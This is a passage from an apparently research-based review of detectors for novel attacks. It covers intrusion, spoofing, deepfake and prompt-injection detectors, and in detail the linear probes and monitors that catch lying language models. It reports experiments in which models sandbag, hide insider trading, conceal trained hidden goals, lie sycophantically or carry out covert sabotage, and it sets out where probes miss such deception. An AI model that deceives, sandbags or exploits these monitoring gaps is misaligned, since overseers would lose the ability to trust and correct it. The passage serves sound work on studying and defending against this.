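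If no score responds to an anomaly, the detector catches it only as often as it falsely flags normal cases, whichever rule it uses to combine the scores. Separate heads can still rely on the same evidence. DRA's four heads, for example, all use the same grid of features, so none of them can detect an anomaly whose grid matches that of a normal image.

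## What happens in fields where attackers invent new methods?

Many of the held-out anomaly types in image benchmarks are simply other datasets, which nobody designed to evade a detector. Attackers do invent new methods in network security, face recognition, deepfake detection and the screening of prompts for AI models. Researchers in each field have trained detectors on some attacks and tested them on others.

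### Network intrusions

A *signature-based* intrusion detector compares network traffic with patterns from known attacks. An *anomaly-based* detector learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags whatever departs from it. Signatures work only after somebody has analysed an attack, so they are weak against *zero-day attacks*, which exploit flaws defenders don't yet know about. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (2021) describes an earlier test in which Snort, a widely used signature tool, detected only 17% of zero-day attacks.

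Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to detecting new ones as anomalies. A classifier recognizes inputs similar to its training examples, and a new attack may not resemble any of them. Ordinary traffic is also so varied that much of what looks unusual is harmless, and analysts have to spend time on every false alarm.

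*Adaptation of the neural network-based IDS to new attacks detection* (2010) reports a neural network that detected 98% of attacks of known types but only 4.26% of attacks of new types. A second kind of classifier detected 97% of the known types of attack and 18.7% of the new ones. Of 17 new attack types, only two had a detection rate of 100%.

An overall score can hide such a failure. NSL-KDD, an old but still popular dataset, has attack types in its test set that don't appear in its training set. *Jev-IDS* (2026) uses a sample of it with 1,126 attacks, 300 of which are new types. A detector that caught every attack of a known type and none of a new type would still have a recall of 73%.

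Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, ran a more careful test on a corrected version of a 2017 dataset. Each example was a *flow*, a summary of one exchange between two computers, with 82 measurements such as packet sizes and timings. Zaro left out one family of attacks at a time, trained on normal traffic and the other five families, and set the threshold for 1% false alarms. The table gives the share of each held-out family that four detectors caught. Random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees, and the isolation forest trained on normal traffic alone:

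| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Transformer network | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding a server from many machines | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Other attacks that disable a server | 98.8% | 97.9% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Scanning for open services | 48.1% | 9.7% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Guessing passwords | 57.3% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Average, including two small families | 76.2% | 40.2% | 22.8% | 10.5% |

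The three detectors trained on attacks caught at least 99.9% of attacks from the families they had trained on. That figure is inflated because flows from a single attack session could appear in both training and test data, but the drop on held-out families is far too large for this overlap to explain. Small changes to known attacks reduced detection much less than a new family did, and the worst of the three detectors still caught 90.9% of the altered versions.

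Transfer between related attack families didn't always work in both directions. After training on other attacks that disable a server, the transformer caught every flood from many machines. After training on those floods, it caught only 3.8% of the other attacks. So two families that look alike to a person may not be interchangeable as training data.

The results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random choices. The random forest caught over 80% of scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. With one of the small families, the transformer caught 88.2% in one run and none in the other four.

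Detectors trained only on normal traffic did worse on average than detectors trained on other attacks, even though leaving an attack type out of the training data doesn't affect them. An autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.901 but caught only 4.6% of attacks, because most attacks scored higher than most normal traffic but not higher than the highest-scoring 1% of it. The exception was scanning, where the isolation forest caught more attacks than any detector trained on other attacks. Running both kinds of detector could therefore cover more attack types, but it would raise more false alarms unless the thresholds were stricter.

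Zaro also tried a simple form of open-set recognition, in which the classifier names the attack family and flags any flow that it isn't confident is normal. XGBoost's average rose from 40.2% to 52.7%, but the random forest's fell from 76.2% to 67.0%. On a second dataset, from 2018, the two tree-based detectors caught all the password guessing even when it was held out, though they again missed most of the scanning. So a good result on one held-out family may not carry over to the same family on another network.

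Training a detector to group normal data in a compact region can help when new attacks differ from the known ones. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues, 2026) proposes CLAD, a method that places each network flow on the surface of a sphere. Training pulls normal flows towards one another and pushes known attacks towards the opposite side. The anomaly score depends only on the angle between a flow and the centre of the normal data.

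The researchers left two attack types out of training and measured AUROC:

| Detector | Heartbleed | SQL injection | Average on known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.072 | 0.996 | 0.9996 |
| Autoencoder variant, normal traffic only | 0.9998 | 0.778 | 0.911 |
| CLAD | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

SQL injection is an attack on web applications, and training included two other web attacks, which probably explains why the plain classifier detected it so easily. Heartbleed exploits a flaw in encryption software and had no close relative in training. The plain classifier ranked nearly all Heartbleed flows as more normal than normal traffic, the kind of failure that the density ratio predicts. CLAD avoided both failures, but there were only two held-out types, and Heartbleed examples are scarce. Zaro excluded Heartbleed because the cleaned 2017 data contained only 11 flows of it.

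Held-out families are also an imperfect substitute for zero-day attacks. In *Zero Day Attacks*, Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju (2026) reviewed 20 years of incidents and found that the novelty lay in the undisclosed flaw, not necessarily in the attackers' behaviour. If the behaviour is familiar, a detector trained on known attacks may do better than tests on held-out families suggest. But if exploiting the flaw leaves no unusual trace in the traffic, neither kind of detector will catch it. Jibunoh and colleagues warn that tests based on new behaviour may overstate how well detectors catch zero-day attacks.

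### Fake faces in front of a camera

A face recognition system can also fail if someone holds up a photograph or wears a mask. This is the closest well-studied case to deceiving a sensor, because the camera works correctly but records a fake face.

In *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019), Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues collected 968 videos of 13 attack types and 660 videos of genuine faces. They trained a network on 12 types and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this for every type. The network sorts the known attacks into eight groups by similarity, without using labels for their types, and learns a separate detector for each group. It then sends each new face to the detector for the group that the face most resembles.

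They report the *equal error rate*, the error when the threshold makes the share of missed attacks equal to the share of rejected genuine faces. Finding that threshold requires examples of the held-out type, so they also report errors at one threshold fixed in advance:

| Held-out type | Equal error rate | Attacks missed, fixed threshold | Genuine faces rejected, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
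| Printed photograph | 2.1% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Paper mask | 5.7% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Video on a screen | 10.0% | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| Makeup to look like someone else | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
| Silicone mask | 18.6% | 24.5% | 12.8% |
| Paper glasses | 20.5% | 17.0% | 22.6% |
| Transparent mask | 26.5% | 58.6% | 13.4% |
| Makeup to hide one's identity | 50.2% | 73.2% | 11.5% |

The average equal error rate over all 13 types was 16.1%, which is not close to the rate for either the printed photographs or the makeup. An equal error rate of 50.2% is no better than chance. Detection also depends on the fixed threshold. An earlier detector had a slightly lower equal error rate on paper glasses (18.6%) but missed 72.2% of them at that threshold, because their scores fell in a different range from those of the known attacks.

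Liu and colleagues found that, in the network's feature space, genuine faces lay much closer to the hardest types of fake than to the others. This makes sense for makeup and transparent masks, since the camera still records much of the wearer's real face. Cues that carry over from one kind of fake to another, such as the texture of paper or the edge of a screen, are absent when most of the face is real.

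Liu and colleagues distinguish attacks that designers know about but leave out of training from attacks that designers don't know about, but then treat the two alike. All 13 attack types in their study were of the first kind. They also made some design choices by comparing results on one held-out type, a pair of novelty glasses, so the glasses weren't fully held out.

Better pre-trained models have since reduced the errors without removing this pattern. The detector in *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) uses a model pre-trained on images and text, then adapted with genuine faces only. It generalized better than existing methods overall but did worse on makeup that hides identity. In *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026), switching to a larger pre-trained model cut the average of the two error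 rates from 23.4% to 13.6% on a dataset not used in training. Most attack types had error rates below 3%, and the remaining errors were mainly on makeup and on attacks that cover only part of the face.

### Deepfakes

Deepfake detectors can train on invented fakes. Shiohara and Yamasaki introduced a well-known version in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images* (2022):

1. Make two copies of a photograph of a real face.
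2. Change one slightly, for example in colour or sharpness, and shift or resize one of them a little.
3. Blend the face from one copy into the other.
4. Train a classifier to tell the blended images from untouched photographs.

The result shows the same person and looks nearly normal, so the classifier can't rely on a strange face or on artifacts specific to one deepfake program. It has to find the border of the blended region, or small mismatches between the face and its surroundings. Many face swaps leave such traces because they also paste a face into an existing picture. A video that a model generates from scratch has no pasted region, so the training fakes don't resemble it.

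Laboratory tests gave little warning of how badly detectors would do on fakes in circulation. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They tested three open-source detectors for each medium, then trained them further on 60% of the new data and tested them on the rest. These are the AUROCs:

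| Medium | Detectors' original tests | Material from 2024 | After further training | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.56–0.73 | 0.90 |

Chandra and colleagues describe AUROC as falling by roughly half, so nearly perfect detectors fell almost to chance. New forgery methods were only part of the cause. Users often submitted material because they couldn't judge it, so the collection probably contains a larger share of hard cases than the internet as a whole. It also included many languages, background music and text over images, which could cause errors even in a detector trained on the same forgery method. The commercial audio score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio.

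Poor tuning explains part of the remaining gap on images. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, retuned one of the simplest open-source detectors and raised its accuracy on the 2024 images by 18 points to 81%, close to the best commercial detector's 82%.

In later tests, detectors still failed badly on unfamiliar material. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which leading detectors did little better than chance on generated images that had fooled people. It also cites a benchmark in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

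### Malicious prompts

Companies that run language models screen prompts for harmful requests, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions placed in material the model reads, such as an email. A classifier for such prompts can use the text or the model's internal activations as input.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on the activations of four language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and test data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to 0.912. For the other three models, it fell by 8 to 16.5 points.

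The probes could partly rely on recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so knowing the source was often enough to tell whether a prompt was malicious. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven ways to reduce this dependence, including removing the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, but none closed the gap.

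Performance on individual datasets varied much more than the overall score suggests. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of one held-out set of harmful requests and 42.8% of another. It caught 98.9% of a held-out set of injections aimed at AI agents, while the probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of them. False alarm rates ranged from 0.4% on one set of ordinary instructions to 17.4% on a collection of office emails.

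A new dataset isn't necessarily a new type of attack, so Fomin also left out whole categories. The table gives the share of malicious prompts that the probe classified correctly, including a small number of harmless prompts in some datasets:

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Attempts to get around safety training | 70.8% | 69.8% |
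| Injections in outside material | 62.3% | 61.6% |

The two sets of harmful requests were similar, so training on one had helped the probe with the other. In the other two categories, removing the related datasets made almost no difference, which suggests that training on one dataset had helped little with the others in its category. However, some mixed datasets also contained attempts to get around safety training, so that category may not have been entirely new to the probe.

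Products built to detect prompt injections still faced the trade-off between misses and false alarms. One caught over 99% of injections in outside material but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Another flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught 8% of those injections. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a useful further check that pairs held-out injections with harmless prompts designed to look like attacks. A detector that has learned only suspicious wording would produce many false alarms on those prompts.

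### Which cues carried over, and what fresh examples added

In all four fields, detectors transferred best to new attacks that had to leave the same traces as known ones. Flooding a server produces unusual volumes of traffic whichever machines send it, and a printed face is flat whoever it shows. Transfer was worst when the new attack kept the normal features that detectors relied on, as makeup on a living face does, or when training had rewarded a cue tied to one source, such as a dataset's wording and formatting or the traces of a particular deepfake program. The names given to attacks were a poor guide to which ones share cues, so defenders can't assume that examples from each named category will cover new attacks in it.

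Fresh examples often helped more than a better method for generalizing. Audio detectors that had been close to guessing became fairly good after further training on material from 2024. Chandra and colleagues suggest that much of the advantage of commercial detectors may come from their training data. The Llama probe correctly classified 69.1% of the prompts in one dataset when all of it was held out of training, and 94.5% of that dataset's test prompts when training included other prompts from the same source.

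Nobody can train a detector on an attack until someone discovers it, so retraining offers no protection before then. Jibunoh and colleagues cite a study in which zero-day vulnerabilities went undetected for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

Even after retraining, detectors may check the wrong part of a video. Before further training, two of the video detectors were 21.3% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models than on other videos, and further training cut the gap to 5.4%. On videos with altered objects, bodies or locations, the gap was still 35.5% after training. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to most video detectors being designed on the assumption that any forgery will be in the face.

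## Do detectors trained on known lies catch other kinds of deception?

When a language model lies, its answer may look ordinary while its activations differ from those behind an honest answer. Researchers train *deception probes* to detect that difference, using honest answers as the normal data and lies they know how to produce as the labelled anomalies. This makes it a form of supervised anomaly training. Most of these probes are linear classifiers, so they can use any feature that separates the two training sets, including features unrelated to deception.

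### From paired prompts to a score

Many later studies build on a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain how it works:

1. Take a simple statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's answer to two different prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person.
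3. Record the activations h at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word), except the last five. Without its ending, the statement doesn't yet reveal whether it is true.
4. Find weights w and a constant b so that 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) estimates the probability that h came from the deceptive prompt.
5. Score a new answer by averaging over its tokens.

Since the same words appear under both prompts, the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction. Its training data includes no lies that the model produced on its own.

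Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on more realistic scenarios. In one, a model acting as a stock trader uses inside information and hides this from its boss. In another, the model is *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives the AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. Recall was reportedly at least 96% with 1% false alarms. But in *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold, and recall fell to 73.2% after they corrected it. So a probe can rank answers very well and still miss more than a quarter of the lies.

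Recall can fall much further when false alarms have to be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure, a probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases with a threshold set for 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% with a threshold set for 1%.

### Transfer from one kind of lie to another

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer more systematically on Llama-3.3-70B. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, and on some of the scenarios from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. But probes trained on these statements had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

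- In *sycophantic lying*, the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
- In *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then violates the user's expectation, so the researchers count it as the lie.

In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of statement, well below chance. The labels probably explain much of this, because that probe's training data counts true statements as lies. A probe that had learned to recognize truth would therefore rank ordinary statements backwards.

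When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the types together, it did about as well on each type as the best separate probe. They conclude that the model does have general directions for truth, which training on one type can fail to find. But the joint probe had trained on examples of every type, so its success is little evidence that it would catch unforeseen ones. Ying and colleagues also warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

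They could also explain which probes transferred. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B, they calculated

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where Σ describes how the test activations vary. This is the cosine of the angle between the two probes, with more weight on directions in which the activations actually differ. It accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. But the formula needs a probe trained on the target type, so nobody can use it to predict performance on an unforeseen one.

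Further training of the monitored model can also change what a probe detects. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the original Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version later trained to be an assistant.

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better pair of prompts could make one probe work everywhere. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small model, and found that the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, as well as other variations on the original wording. These are the average AUROCs over ten test sets:

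| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each set | 0.797 |

The best single probe gained only 0.032, even though Natarajan and colleagues chose it using some examples from three of the ten datasets. Choosing a separate probe for each dataset gained 0.108, but they chose these probes after seeing the results. To test whether knowing the type in advance would be enough, they generated new examples of all 16 types. The probe designed for a type beat the original probe for 12 of the 16 types and ranked among the best three for eight.

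Matching the probe to the type of deception helped most in a test where models had a reason to contradict facts they knew. The original probe's AUROC was 0.374, and using prompts about lying under pressure raised it to 0.697. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson answering a question about software problems in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

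Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organizations decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match. Nobody knows which probe to choose for unforeseen deception, and running all of them would add false alarms.

### Information that the probe leaves unused

In the same study, probes trained on part of a test set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of ten cases. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers, but the transferred probes weren't using it.

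For example, suppose that every lie in a set of role-play scenarios contradicts something the model knows and uses theatrical language, while the honest answers do neither. Either feature alone separates the training data perfectly, so the data don't determine which one a probe will rely on. A probe might give theatrical language a weight of 3 and contradiction a weight of 1, so that the training lies score 4 and the honest answers 0. A plainly worded lie would then score only 1, while an honest but theatrical answer would score 3.

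In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-play scenarios. It had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two sets of answers about insider trading, and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target data reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, respectively. These probes used only the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most, so the useful information lay within directions already present in the role-play data.

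Yoo and Skapars then looked for a small subset of those directions that would transfer. They added one direction at a time, keeping whichever most improved detection on labelled target data, but still fitted the probe's weights to the role-play data alone. Between eight and 15 directions were enough on average. They also tried choosing directions without target data. A language model read the role-play examples at the two extremes of each direction, described what distinguished them, and rated how well the difference might carry over to other settings. The two sets with the most room for improvement gave these AUROCs:

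| Test set | All directions | Chosen from descriptions | Chosen with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, harder set | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Descriptions alone closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, which differed most from the training data. The directions the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full set. So a direction's weight in a probe is a poor guide to whether it will help detect other kinds of deception.

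Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the directions their probes would use before training on any labelled test data. They had a small Llama model answer questions as eight deceptive characters, including a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, including a fact checker. They averaged the model's activations for each character, found the main directions in which these averages differed, and trained probes on each answer's position along the first three directions. Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, this method improved transfer between most pairs of datasets. The largest gains were for pairs with poor transfer, but some pairs that had transferred well got worse.

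Jayabahu shows how a probe can score far below chance even when the truth is easy to read from the activations. In a simple game, a model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, from its prompt. It should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish "the value is 1" from "the expected answer is 1", because the two always agree. With a rival they always disagree, so a probe that follows the expected answer ranks the truth backwards.

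One version of Gemma 2 9B, trained by reward, lied to rivals every time. In conversations with rivals, the probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had 1.000. The second probe was trained on more examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating truth from the expected answer. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be detecting information copied from the prompt rather than anything like a belief.

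### Obedience and templates as easy cues

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such mistaken cues in probes from earlier studies. They had models answer questions as characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected correct answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants. At first, each answer kept the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the character's prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt, which removed that cue.

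They also built a test in which the false answer obeys an instruction and the true one doesn't. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four earlier probes and a new one:

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
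| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The results of the probe trained on true and false answers to the same prompt barely changed when the prompts were shared, which makes sense because the prompt had never helped it tell true answers from false ones in training. But on the obedience test, it ranked nearly every false answer as more truthful than the true ones. Lying and disobeying had apparently occurred together in its training data.

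The new probe's training data include questions with an instruction to always answer wrongly, followed by both a correct and an incorrect answer. Truth and obedience conflict in these examples, so the probe has to separate them. Its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising after this training. Its score of 0.976 with shared prompts is better evidence, because the probe never trained on those characters. Von Klinski and colleagues still expect to find more misleading cues. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for misleading cues almost perfectly, but had an AUROC of 0.171 with shared prompts.

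*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much better transfer. Nyoma trained a probe on 12 facts about geography, with an honest answer and a lie for each, then tested it on science and history. The AUROC was 1.000, as it was for every other combination of the three subjects. However, all the lies followed the same instructions for a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions, so a probe could get a perfect score by detecting the game rather than the lies.

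Changing the subject from geography to history therefore tests new examples of a known type. Testing a new type would require a different way of getting the model to lie, which Nyoma acknowledges the experiment doesn't include. Another experiment in the paper comes closer by changing both the model family and the format of the lies, using a representation that allows comparisons between models. The average AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.933 when only the model family changed.

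### Lies that nobody requested

Researchers usually get training lies by telling a model to lie, but the lies that matter in use are mostly ones that nobody requested. Luikham compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B. A probe trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. The spontaneous probe also had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them also detects the more obvious ones. Alternatively, the spontaneous probe's noisier labels, which came from a language model, may have made it less likely to rely on quirks of the setting.

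The 0.918 figure comes from the combination of token positions that transferred best. Recognizing the type of deception was much harder. A probe trained on instructed examples to distinguish invention, omission and honesty correctly identified 99.5% of honest answers, but only 39.3% of spontaneous omissions and 16.4% of spontaneous inventions.

Detection of spontaneous deception was worse on other data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.98 on Llama-3.3-70B. It separated instructed deception from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely separated spontaneous deception from them. The spontaneous cases had little effect on the overall AUROC because they made up only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive test answers. Ranking every instructed lie correctly and the spontaneous ones at random would still have given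 an AUROC of 0.979.

A model may also lie because its developers trained it to. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, includes both lies caused by prompts and lies caused by training. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors did little better than chance in many of its settings. Cooney and colleagues doubted that all the models in such tests were really lying, so they trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a hidden behaviour, reason about it openly in their *chain of thought* (the text a model writes before answering), and deny it when asked. One version privately assumed that the user was a woman and chose feminine forms when translating into French, but told the user it had no information about their gender.

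The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies by the original models, the three detectors that didn't read the chain of thought had medians between 0.81 and 0.85. On the models trained to lie, the instruction-pair probe and a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers fell to about 0.5, and a probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" fell to 0.65. Only a language model that read the chain of thought still did well, at 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

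### Is the model deceiving anyone?

A low score could also mean that the test labels are wrong. Smith and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of labelling deception with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may intend to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. An observer could check whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. The equivalent test for a language model is to vary what the prompt implies about its audience, but this may also change what the model believes or what role it thinks it should play.

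This doubt affects some of the standard tests. In the insider-trading scenario, the prompt tells the model to act as a trading bot called Alpha. The bot deceives its boss, but the model may regard both as characters in a story. In an early version of one Liars' Bench dataset, the user asked for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter, then told the user it had done so deliberately. The dataset's rule would label the answer as deceptive despite this admission. The prompts have since been made less heavy-handed.

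If a fifth of the answers labelled deceptive are harmless role-play, and a perfect deception detector gives them the same scores as honest answers, its AUROC would be only 0.90. A probe that also responds to role-play could have a higher AUROC while producing more false alarms in use.

Researchers also disagree about whether a detector should flag false claims made in role-play. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's false claims as lies even when it is playing a conspiracy theorist, because users encounter the same false statements either way. Natarajan and colleagues want probes that can tell worrying deception from harmless role-play. Flagging the conspiracy theorist would therefore count as a correct detection in the first study and a false alarm in the second.

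One alternative is to detect *knowing falsehoods*, statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues think this is promising because such examples are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. If they relied on its chain of thought, they would label any deception the model doesn't write down as honest, so they couldn't test whether a detector catches it.

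Cooney and colleagues describe a circularity in testing lie detectors. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need some way of detecting the lie. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect, and the lies for which a new detector would be most useful are the hardest to include.

### Testing the case for broader training

Detectors may transfer poorly because their training sets have been too narrow. The strongest evidence for broader training comes from *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including chats, deception games and AI agents at work. Nearly all the lies contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on knowing what a particular model believes.

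They then monitored AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their normal work. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 in two sets of tests, slightly higher than those of the best language models that monitored only the agents' actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on one large agent caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the main language-model monitor did. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out.

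The follow-up question makes unfamiliar sabotage easier to detect, because denying an action that appears in the transcript is a kind of lie the probe was trained on. But the question has to cover the action. On the longer tasks, the general question produced too many false alarms, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked specifically about a hidden side task, which they could do because they knew what anomaly they were looking for. The agents were also explicitly told to do the hidden task, so these tests don't show whether the probes would catch an agent that decided on sabotage by itself.

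A harder test used lies that a reader couldn't identify from the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide something, added one of their own, and asked each about hidden goals. The probes' AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on one. This is good evidence that training on easily labelled lies can help detect a different kind. However, asking the models "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing their probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probes.

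The probe's worst result was on a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked about it without an example, in which case it wasn't lying. When the conversation included an example of the behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but an auditor who doesn't already know about the hidden goal couldn't tell a sincere denial from a lie the probe missed, which makes the labelling problem hard to escape.

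The same problem is clearer in a model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves. It recommends a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers who ask about renting computer chips, and denies having this goal. When the prompt said the user was a business customer, the probe caught 94% of these denials with 2% false alarms. When the prompt said the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal in this role. An auditor who questioned it only in that role would probably find nothing wrong.

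## Can tampering be caught without an example of it?

A model can tamper with a measurement without making any statement that a lie detector could check, and overseers may have no labelled examples of successful tampering to train on. Mechanistic anomaly detection, as ARC proposed it, needs neither statements nor labelled examples of tampering, because it compares each new case only with cases in a trusted set.

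### Normal reasons and other reasons

Let f(x) be a number describing a model's output for input x, such as how strongly it predicts that a diamond will stay in view of the cameras. Over a trusted set, f varies around its average, E[f]. For a new input x*, ARC asks how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms behind that normal variation. If they account for little of it, the rest comes from some other mechanism.

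In ARC's vault example, the picture normally stays the same because the diamond's atoms stay where they are. If a robber swapped the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames of video, the picture would still stay the same, but no longer for that reason. Testing whether the usual explanation still holds would therefore reveal the swap, even though no camera could.

ARC allows for the possibility that a small share ε of the trusted cases involve unnoticed tampering. Suppose three mechanisms lead the model to predict that the diamond will stay in view, and they account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases. If developers are confident that ε is at most 1%, only the rarest mechanism could be tampering, and the detector flags new predictions that depend on it. This method fails if normal predictions come from 1,000 equally common mechanisms. Each would account for 0.1% of cases,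 so any could be tampering, and the detector would flag everything.

When ARC made the proposal in 2022, it had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible. Experiments have used simpler signs that a model is working unusually, such as measurements that disagree or activations far from those in trusted cases.

### A benchmark with several measurements

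Roger and colleagues built four datasets in which each case has several measurements of one outcome:

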